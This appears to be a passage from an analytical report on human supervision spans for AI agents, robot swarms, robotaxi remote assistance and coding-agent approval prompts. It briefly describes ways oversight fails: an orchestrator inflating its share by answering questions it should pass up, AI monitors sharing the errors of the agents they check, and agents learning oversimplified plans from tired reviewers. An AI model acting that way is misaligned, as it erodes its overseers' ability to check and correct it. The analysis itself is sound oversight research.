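Suppose each agent asks 1.2 questions an hour and the person spends 4 minutes on each, so one agent takes up 4.8 minutes of every hour. At 70% utilisation, the level above which robot operators tended to perform worse, the person has 42 minutes an hour for questions. That is enough for 42/4.8 = 8.75 agents.

If an orchestrator answers 75% of the questions, each agent sends the person 0.3 questions an hour. Answering them takes 1.2 minutes per agent each hour, so the span rises to 35 agents.

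But the orchestrator will mostly answer the easy questions. If the remaining quarter take 8 minutes each, an agent takes up 2.4 minutes of the person's time an hour and the span is 17.5 agents. If all the questions originally averaged 4 minutes, the hard quarter already made up half of the person's work, so an orchestrator that answers the other three quarters removes only half of the work.

The person also needs to know whether the orchestrator's answers are good. The orchestrator gives each agent 0.9 answers an hour, so checking 10% of them at 4 minutes each adds 0.36 minutes of work per agent per hour. This lowers the span to about 15 agents.

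Suppose finally that 5% of the orchestrator's answers are wrong and that the person catches every wrong answer they check. Fifteen agents receive 13.5 answers an hour, and the person doesn't see about 12 of them. So about 0.6 wrong answers an hour go unseen, or roughly five in an eight-hour day.

The whole calculation fits in one formula, where q is the share of questions the orchestrator answers, t is the minutes the person spends on each remaining question, and c is the share of the orchestrator's answers that the person checks:

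agents = 42 / (1.2 × [(1 − q)t + 4qc])

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Agents supported | Wrong answers unseen per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 0.6 |
| Orchestrator answers 50% of questions | 8.3 | 0.2 |
| Orchestrator answers 90% | 30.2 | 1.5 |
| Remaining questions take 4 minutes | 26.9 | 1.1 |
| Remaining questions take 12 minutes | 10.6 | 0.4 |
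| Person checks no answers | 17.5 | 0.8 |
| Person checks half the answers | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 10% of the orchestrator's answers are wrong | 15.2 | 1.2 |

Over these ranges, the result depends most on the share of questions the orchestrator answers. At 90%, the person supports twice as many agents as at 75%. At 50%, the person supports slightly fewer than with no orchestrator, because the remaining questions are still assumed to take 8 minutes each and the checks also take time. This share is also the easiest number to inflate, since an orchestrator can raise it by answering questions it should have passed up to the person.

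The orchestrator's error rate doesn't affect how many agents one person can supervise. If the orchestrator is wrong twice as often, the person is just as busy and can still supervise 15 agents, but twice as many wrong answers go unnoticed. Checking more answers catches more errors but uses up the time the orchestrator saved. Once the person checks two thirds of the answers, the span is back to 8.75 agents.

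Whether the orchestrator has extended the person's span depends on how often the person would have been wrong. After the checks, 4.5% of the orchestrator's answers are still wrong. If a person answering the same questions would also get at least 4.5% wrong, perhaps through haste, the larger team makes errors no more often. If the person would get only 1% wrong, part of the apparent gain is work that somebody will have to do later, when the errors are found. Measured error rates for real orchestrators, given later, matter more here than refining the formula.

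### Where agents differ from employees

The first difference is that firms can copy agents. Correcting an employee changes how one person works, but a better instruction can go to every copy of an agent at once. Agents also don't need a manager to help them with their careers. According to Fortune (2026), coaching and mentoring are the first things to suffer when a boss has 12 people instead of six. A person might therefore manage more agents than employees with the same effort. But a bad instruction also reaches every copy, and a team of identical agents has no colleague with different experience who might notice the mistake.

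Copying also makes errors correlated, which makes a second opinion less valuable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They did so more often if both were accurate overall, came from the same developer, or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a measure that corrects for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

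In the worked example, the firm might save the person's checking time by having a second agent check every answer. The person could then support 17.5 agents, and the orchestrator would give them about 0.8 wrong answers an hour. If the checker missed a tenth of these, fewer than 0.1 an hour would get through. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the orchestrator and missed half, 0.4 would get through. That is still fewer than the 0.6 that got past the person's 10% sample, so an AI checker can be useful even if its errors are correlated with the orchestrator's. But unless a person checked some answers, nobody would know whether the checker was missing a tenth or a half.

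Agreement between the two agents wouldn't show that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when one model checks another and they agree, the system flags nothing, even if both are wrong. The paper's experiments pair each claim with its logical opposite, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposes some errors without an answer key, but few everyday questions from agents come with a ready-made opposite.

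An orchestrator also bears no liability. A human deputy who approves a bad payment may lose their job, and knowing this encourages care. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that the consequences of an AI system's actions fall on others, outside the process that chose those actions. Developers can train agents to be cautious without that fear, but a person who delegates to an orchestrator still keeps all the responsibility that a manager would share with a human deputy. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how one human is then legally responsible for agents that act faster and more often than that human can follow. It adds that agents used as monitors are open to the same risks as the agents they monitor.

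A responsible person will therefore want to make some decisions themselves, however good the orchestrator is. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models the effect on a manager's span. Each subordinate takes up some of the manager's time. AI shrinks the routine part of that time, but a fixed part f remains for consequential decisions, such as an editor's choice to run a contested story. As AI improves, the span rises towards a limit of 1/f. Farach assumes the fixed part and doesn't measure it, and notes that the model describes managers of people, so applying it to agents needs a separate test.

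If the fixed part were 3 minutes per agent per hour, or 5% of the person's time, nobody could supervise more than 20 agents. At 70% utilisation the ceiling would be 14, slightly below the 15 in the worked example. Farach suggests that some of these decisions can disappear where experiments are easy to run, because agents can try several alternatives and compare the results. That would work for two designs of a web page, but not for a payment or a published story, which nobody can take back.

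## A swarm of a hundred robots under one commander

In the experiments with simulated robots, every robot needed its own instructions, and one person could keep at most nine moving. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted one person to direct up to 250 real ones. Its OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) funded two teams, which tested swarms of drones and small ground vehicles at military training sites built to look like towns.

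The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, among about 45 buildings. The robots had to find printed markers that stood for enemy fighters, bombs, medics and high-value targets. Some markers had radio beacons that could put a robot out of action. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured how hard one team's commanders worked and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

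### From one command to many robots

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. To search the outside of a building, the commander pointed at it and chose a tactic called "Surveil". A program called the dispatcher assigned the job to nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. When a drone's battery ran low, another could fly out and take over. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares a tactic to a play in American football, which the quarterback picks and then adjusts to the weather and the defence.

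The team also wrote mission plans in advance and tested them in simulation. A plan contained many tactics, and the commander could launch a whole phase with one signal.

The other team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, used a flat map. As Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, the operator drew a symbol for the tactic and sketched the area it should cover. Software divided the tactic into jobs and assigned them using "bids" from the robots, which were scores based on factors such as distance, battery level and condition. One mission opened with three fixed-wing aircraft scanning the site. A minute later quadcopters began scanning three smaller areas, and a minute after that ground robots set off for two zones in the north. The operator sent out every available robot using nine tactics and 14 sketched lines and points. The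 operator could also land all the drones at once with an emergency command on a separate radio channel.

### Command complexity

Command complexity describes how an operator's effort grows with the number of robots. If the robots work independently and each needs its own commands, twice as many robots take twice the effort. If the operator has to coordinate them, effort grows faster than the number of robots. In an example from Taranta and colleagues, two robots push the corners of a box, and the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

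When software assigns the robots, the commander's effort depends on the number of tactics rather than the number of robots. Effort can even stay constant as the swarm grows. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes another OFFSET system, in which the user draws where the rovers should gather. Every rover receives the same drawing, so commanding a hundred takes no more drawing than commanding ten.

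People sometimes group robots without being told to. In one experiment in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 23 people each guided three simulated robots to a series of goals. When steering became too much work, operators stopped sending each robot to its own goal. Instead, they spread the robots out and used whichever was nearest to a goal, which Goodrich and colleagues call a "zone defense".

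Group commands don't remove the work of helping robots that get into trouble. If g is the number of tactics, T the time each takes to set up, n the number of robots, p the share that need individual help and t the time each of those takes, then

effort = gT + pnt

If commanding one robot takes 30 seconds, commanding a hundred individually takes 50 minutes. Giving groups of robots ten tactics instead, at a minute each, takes 10 minutes. If 5% of the robots then need a minute of help each, the total rises to 15 minutes, but if 30% do, it rises to 40 and most of the saving is gone. The time spent helping still grows with the number of robots, so group commands save the most time when robots can recover from problems without help.

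### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues studied two commanders, who had both helped build the system and usually took turns. A chest strap recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise around them. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload score, with 60 or more counting as overload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

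Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 were in the overload range, or about 3%. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The rate varied widely from shift to shift:

| Shift | Commander | Robots available | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 14 November | First | 93 physical, up to 118 simulated | 0.5% |
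| 16 November | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Second | 81 physical and 30 simulated, or 125 simulated | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | Both | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% (first commander only) |

The number of robots doesn't explain these differences. The first commander's worst shift was with 26 simulated robots, which the team used in a hotel conference room because of rain. Three days later, the same person commanded 93 physical robots and was hardly ever overloaded.

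The second commander's shift on 17 November shows that system failures affected workload more than the number of robots did. The longest overload of the exercise came while the mobile network was failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated robots. The commander kept preparing tactics that the system couldn't carry out. Half an hour later, with the system working, the same commander was directing more than 100 simulated robots at a mostly normal workload.

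Traffic jams also contributed to overload. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors, the team tried to launch everything at once and keep as many robots as possible moving. Many blocked one another near the launch area. The commander would normally have given them time to clear the jam themselves, but began issuing new tactics early because visitors were watching. During those first 35 minutes, 16% of the scores were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest overload that day came after most of the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active, disabled or in need of new batteries.

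Both commanders also singled out having to choose robots one by one. The dispatcher treated real and simulated drones alike, so a tactic could launch real drones while people were standing among them. On one shift, the first commander had to select only the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. This is a case of control loss, because the dispatcher had no rule limiting it to the simulated drones the commander wanted. The commander could prevent the mistake only by taking over the dispatcher's job of selecting drones, so the effort again grew with the number of robots.

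The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average for visual workload, taken from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. Watching the swarm was probably one of the commander's largest demands, and the score could not have reflected a sudden rise in it. Stress may have raised some scores, because it increases heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the calculated scores. The 3% figure could therefore be too high or too low, although the commanders also described the main causes of overload afterwards.

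### Was it really a hundred?

On the main days with one commander, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots available. The team passed 100 only by adding simulated robots, which carried out their tactics automatically and couldn't get blocked. The physical robots didn't all work at once. On the visitors' day, 74 of the 91 took off or drove out during the first 35 minutes, and many were soon out of action.

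When the team fielded 140 physical robots, two people commanded them, each responsible for half of the team's area. The first commander found that this lowered the workload, but the second found the workload higher because the two had to talk more and it was sometimes unclear which of them had caused something near the boundary.

Northrop Grumman had one operator running 174 physical robots at once by the end of the exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. But Taranta and colleagues did not measure the operator's workload and leave a full user study to future work.

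### Who else was there

The 174 robots had one operator, who worked within a much larger team. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator turned those decisions into tactics. A "health engineer" watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots. A field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine support staff, and an engineer from the radio supplier helped with the network. Taranta and colleagues settled on these roles over several years of exercises, and report that one person could handle each role without being overloaded.

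The commander in Adams and colleagues' paper also had help. Team members changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones, and another member told the commander which plans and tactics to launch. But both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

Whether these people belong in the ratio depends on what it is meant to measure. Choosing the tactics, diagnosing a robot and watching for a dangerous flight are supervision, because they are parts of instructing, checking and stopping. Changing a battery isn't, and Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the machines improve. If only Northrop Grumman's commander, operator and health engineer count as supervisors, the ratio was 58 robots per person. If the field officer and support staff count as well, it was about 14. The figure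 of 174 is the number of robots one person can send commands to, but other people were doing some of the supervising.

### Why group commands worked

The tactics were well rehearsed, and Northrop Grumman's operator used only 13 different ones during the whole event. An overhead scan, for example, always worked the same way, though the operator could set its area, height and number of drones. The operator therefore knew roughly what the robots would do before launching it. A person supervising an orchestrator that writes its own plan in ordinary language has no such fixed list to learn.

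The operator could also see each robot's position and task from its icon, which changed colour when the robot was disabled or lost contact. Tactics turned green when they succeeded and red when they failed. On Northrop Grumman's map, places the swarm had seen faded to magenta over 20 minutes, so the operator could tell where information was missing or out of date.

This only works while the information is current. When the network slowed down, Adams and colleagues' map fell half a minute or more behind the robots, and the first commander kept sending out robots knowing the map was wrong. "We were flying blind," the commander said afterwards. Relying on one program to assign work also creates a single point of failure. Taranta and colleagues acknowledge that if their tactics software fails, nobody can command the swarm.

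The missions suited group commands as well. Scanning a town is easy to divide because what one drone finds rarely affects the work of another two streets away. Northrop Grumman's ground robots couldn't steer accurately enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly took part in the first phase, scouting. Taranta and colleagues say they would have needed more tactics if the robots had been able to coordinate assaults and secure buildings. The printed markers also spared the commander much of the work of judging uncertain sightings. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition could raise the workload.

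### The errors nobody counted

Neither team reported how many problems its commander or operator missed. Adams and colleagues measured workload and describe the missions as successful, but they don't report how long the commander took to notice when a robot went wrong. Taranta and colleagues report that a swarm of 100 robots detected markers about 600 times in its first 20 minutes, but an operator could have overlooked several stuck robots in that time.

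Someone overseeing a hundred robots may feel comfortable partly because they don't know which ones need help, so a normal workload doesn't prove that one person can supervise them all. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, operators lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to problems waiting in a queue. Goodrich and colleagues found something similar when 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. If the robot could follow a route by itself and no alarm sounded when it stopped, people took significantly longer to notice and help it. An alarm removed the difference.

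The field exercises show that trained developers could command large groups of robots without being overloaded for long, but they don't establish how many one person can supervise. In the interview, Adams calls the results a first step rather than "a final solution".

The records may already contain some of the missing evidence. Adams and colleagues' system logged blocked robots minute by minute, along with the tactics the commander issued. The time between a lasting blockage and the commander's response would give a rough measure of how quickly the commander noticed problems, and comparing shifts would help show whether that time lengthened as the swarm grew. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a later study involving Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing, came closer to measuring awareness directly. Participants answered questions during their tasks about what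 was going on. The study also estimated their workload, which never reached the overload range.

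## Robotaxis and the people who answer their requests

The OFFSET teams flew their swarms for a few days at a time on military sites. Robotaxis also far outnumber the people overseeing them, but they carry paying passengers through ordinary traffic around the clock. Waymo, the leading US operator, had more than 3,000 cars in February 2026 and about 70 people on duty to answer the cars' requests.

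### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, the car drives itself and requests help from a person in uncertain situations, such as an unusual road closure. The person answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared this to a dispatcher advising a human driver. In remote driving, a person controls the car from a distance, so a delay in the connection is more dangerous. Tesla allows remote driving at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

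In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes requests that range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. A person answers in "a matter of seconds" on average, then returns to a common pool. Waymo adds that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

The assistants don't watch the cars between requests. They mainly do one of a supervisor's four jobs, answering questions, and a car sends them no request if it misreads a situation without registering uncertainty. The number of cars per assistant therefore doesn't measure how many cars one person can supervise.

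### What 43 cars per assistant leaves out

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported 3,000 cars and 70 remote assistants on shift, or about 43 cars per assistant. Each assistant has fewer than 43 cars on the road, because the 3,000 includes cars that are parked or charging. But at a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to its operating fleet, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

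The 70 include a US-based team that deals with collisions, police and towing, but not the rider support staff who talk to passengers in stranded cars or the crews who fetch the cars. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) also mentions incident managers who work around the clock and more than 100 specialists on call. These teams handle problems the car and the assistant couldn't solve.

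Nor can all 70 assistants answer every request. Waymo certifies them for particular tasks, and only the US team handles the most complex ones.

The fleet has since grown to roughly 4,000 cars, and Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At 43 cars per assistant, the larger fleet would need about 465 assistants on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer people per car over time because its cars keep sending fewer requests per mile.

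### Does the ratio show that the cars drive themselves?

A commentary on the website Human Progress cites the ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars.

According to Waymo's figures, 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, which adds up to 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars give about 400,000 rides a week, so there is less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride, even if the assistants are never idle. The fleet drives about ten miles for every ride, which takes much longer than two minutes, so the assistants can't be driving the cars remotely.

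But the ratio doesn't show that requests are rare. If an answer takes 30 seconds and assistants are busy 70% of the time, each can answer 84 requests an hour, or about 2.5 per ride. Only the number of requests would show how common they are, and all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often people help. Waymo considers its figures a trade secret and argues that the raw number means little when cars resolve most questions themselves. It could address that objection by publishing a separate count of the requests that people answered.

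Waymo's letter reports that over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. This is good evidence about the safety of the whole system, including its assistants, but it doesn't measure how often their advice is wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this case shows that the software doesn't always catch an assistant's mistake, though a single case isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

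### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car asked a human assistant to confirm that it could go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days. The car stood still until the assistant answered, which made the assistant a gate, or a human in the loop.

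According to Waymo's filing, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so the figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in SFCTA's account is a count of stops. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

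More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. A car that waited 40 minutes counts the same in that figure as one that waited three, and Waymo declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of intersections and that other drivers had to swerve around them.

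*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including those on their way to the burning substation. Stalled cars also blocked public transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which lasted 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were already receiving 40% more calls than usual, called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Dispatchers and firefighters ended up doing work that Waymo's staff couldn't get to, but no count of cars per assistant includes them.

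The backups failed for the same reasons as the normal service. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its hotline responses. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said the outage had affected local connectivity, which delayed some confirmations, and some of the company's facilities lost power.

Unlike the drones that operators overlooked in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, Waymo's cars reported that they were waiting, but too many did so at once.

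### A queue that works until everyone asks at once

Average demand is a poor guide to staffing, as a hypothetical company illustrates. It has 300 cars in each of four cities. Each car sends about one request an hour, at random times, and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. Answering these requests keeps an average of ten people busy. The company employs 16, so they are busy 62.5% of the time, below the 70% limit from the robot studies.

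The company can give each city its own team of four or put all 16 assistants in one pool. Now the power fails in one city, and 200 cars stop at dark signals and ask for confirmation at the same moment. With requests answered in order of arrival, standard queueing formulas give these results:

| Situation | Four teams of 4 | One pool of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait on an ordinary day | 6 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
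| Time until all 200 cars have an answer | 25 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Longest wait in the other three cities because of the surge | No extra wait | 6 minutes |
| Time to get each answer if the 200 cars ask again after every 5 minutes of driving | 24 minutes | 7 minutes |

The last row is closest to a real power cut, because a car that gets past one dark signal soon reaches another. The queue then lasts until the power returns or the company takes cars off the road.

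The company's yearly statistics would hardly show any of this, because its cars send about 10.5 million requests a year and 200 more make no visible difference to the average. If the company had only enough staff for the average load, cars would still block intersections for many minutes.

### What pooling can and can't do

Pooling works well on ordinary days because independent requests partly even out. If a company expects 100 requests in an hour, the actual number typically differs by about 10, or 10%. If it expects 10,000, the typical difference is about 100, or 1%, so a larger pool needs proportionally fewer spare staff. Pooling also helps when a site fails. Waymo, for example, can move work between its four assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

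This advantage disappears when many requests have the same cause. If a power cut stops a third of the cars, a fleet twice as large sends twice as many requests at once, so the number of spare staff has to grow with the fleet. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) modelled remote support centres where requests arrive in large batches. The staff needed in their model also grows in proportion to batch size. Their batches come mainly from single cars that send many simulated versions of what might happen next, but they note that disasters also produce them. They still found remote support far more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

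*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If 147,000 cars needed help at the same time in an emergency, there would be nearly eight cars per operator, and the last ones would wait more than half an hour.

Pooling can also spread the delay to other cities. In the example, cars in cities with working traffic lights wait up to six minutes behind the 200. The company could answer those cars first, but then the 200 would wait longer.

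Some requests also depend on one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have to free the cars in a particular order. That order is hard to follow if each request goes to whichever assistant is available and each assistant sees only one car at a time.

### More staff or fewer questions

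To answer all 200 cars within a minute, the hypothetical company would need 100 assistants instead of 16, and most of them would be idle nearly all year. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study, still wants federal rules requiring backup staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that a company could cope with an earthquake.

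Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context and makes the cars less likely to send requests. If this cut the 200 requests in the example to 20, the pool would answer them all in under a minute. Waymo also told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems and had given hotline staff more training, but it wouldn't say when it would increase its capacity.

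Answering a shared question once takes much less work than answering it 200 times, but someone has to recognise what the requests have in common. Waymo's alert checks for dark traffic signals. An earthquake could raise questions about blocked roads, damaged bridges and lost connections at once, and no single answer would cover them.

Zoox, which also replied to Markey, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer robotaxis available if they have too much to do. Zoox gives up some rides to keep response times short, and this works best if the company acts before the cars are stuck. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests had surged, and the city received most of its reports of stalled cars after that.

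### The same problem with software agents

Software agents can have even more in common than cars in one city. They may run on the same model, follow the same written instruction and rely on the same database or login service. Suppose eight agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes five minutes. Their supervisor is busy 67% of the time. If the login service fails and all eight ask at once, the last agent waits 35 minutes before the supervisor turns to it.

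An orchestrator could help a great deal here by recognising that the eight questions had one cause, asking the person once, and passing the answer on to every agent. But it might group questions that only look alike. If seven agents can't log in because the service is down, and the eighth can't because someone has withdrawn its access, one answer won't fit them all. And if the orchestrator needs the same login service, it will stop along with the agents, much as the surge slowed both Waymo's assistants and its hotline.

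Waymo's cars stopped and reported their uncertainty. It would be worse if every agent misread a shared instruction in the same way and none asked about it, because the person's queue would stay empty.

What agents do while they wait also matters. A car can hold up an ambulance if it waits in an intersection, but is only late if it waits at the kerb. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. The equivalent for a software agent is to pause where its unfinished work can't harm anything else, such as before it starts to change a shared database rather than halfway through.

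## Approval prompts in coding agents

Many coding agents routinely show the developer a proposed action and wait for permission before they run a command, change a file or contact an outside service. The developer is a human in the loop for each of these actions. Some of Waymo's cars worked similarly during the San Francisco power cut, when they stood still at dark traffic signals until a person confirmed that they could go.

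Reviewing the finished code can't replace approval prompts, because an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by opening the wrong file, without leaving any trace in the code. But a developer who has to approve every small step gets little benefit from the agent, so many tools also offer broader permissions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), one approval may cover a single action, a whole plan or the rest of a session.

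### How prompts add up

Suppose each agent sends 20 requests an hour, and the developer needs 30 seconds per request to recall what the agent was doing, read the request and decide.

| Agents | Requests per hour | Average gap between requests | Time needed per hour | Time until the 50th request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| 4 | 80 | 45 seconds | 40 minutes | 38 minutes |
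| 12 | 240 | 15 seconds | 2 hours | 13 minutes |

Four agents bring the developer close to 70% utilisation, and twelve would fully occupy more than two people. If the developer stopped reading the prompts and clicked "approve" after two seconds, that change alone would raise fan-out fifteenfold, to 63 agents at the same utilisation.

The rate of 20 an hour is invented, and real rates vary widely. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained of having to click something every ten seconds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that some people switch the prompts off because they would otherwise face hundreds in a session.

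Several requests can also be open at once. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that if the software has only one slot for the "current request", an answer can apply to a request the person never saw. Giving each request its own number prevents this. When agents launch other agents, someone also has to decide where the new agents' requests go. The version of Claude Code examined in *Harness Engineering* (2026) automatically refused all such requests from background agents but let foreground agents ask the person. Automatic refusal avoids interrupting the person, but it also blocks harmless steps that the person would have allowed.

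### What experienced users do

In late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from that period. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

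More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Claude also stops by itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops Claude initiated, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It may also fail to ask when it should, like the booking agent that guessed a departure city.

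In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users learn to supervise by exception, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits figures from its own staff, whose interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People also examine some requests more closely than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of requests to carry out a single action. Users who reject a plan may only want something changed, but the rejection suggests that they read it.

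The same figures could mean that many users stop checking what the agent does. Each figure is an average over many users, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the people who interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges, and longer turns would leave more time to interrupt. Some interruptions don't catch mistakes, since in 17% of them Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

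A survey of 203 developers gives some support to this less favourable interpretation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and did not use more safeguards. The most common reason developers gave for stepping in, named by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent's general direction keeps the work on track but may not stop a destructive command in time.

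Counts of approvals and interruptions can't show whether users have learned to supervise by exception or have stopped looking. Anthropic would need to know how many serious mistakes agents made in each session and what share of them users stopped in time. It would also have to follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th and compare tasks of similar difficulty. Users who had learned to supervise by exception would stop at least as large a share of the mistakes while approving fewer actions by hand. If they had stopped looking, they would stop a smaller share or notice mistakes later.

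### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues expect the share to fall because repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, and because people who do less of the work themselves know less about it and lose practice in judging it. They are then poorly prepared to recognise a dangerous request when one finally arrives.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make careful review even harder. They cite no measured case of this loop.

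They cite more evidence from agents for some claims than for others. For approval fatigue, they cite sources on agents, but these include Anthropic's own account, a developer's blog post and an anonymously written website. They also cite a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. The evidence cited for it comes mostly from systems that recommend something and leave the person to act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) relies on one such study, from 1999, in which people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

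The evidence on loss of skill is the least directly about agents. It includes studies of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI assistance and people who wrote essays with a chatbot, and a 1995 experiment on how automation affects operators' performance. The most relevant evidence on agents is an interview study in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. None of these studies measured whether the same people become worse at supervising agents after months of doing it.

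Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is under way. This difference also makes it harder to draw conclusions about agents from studies of essay writers and endoscopists.

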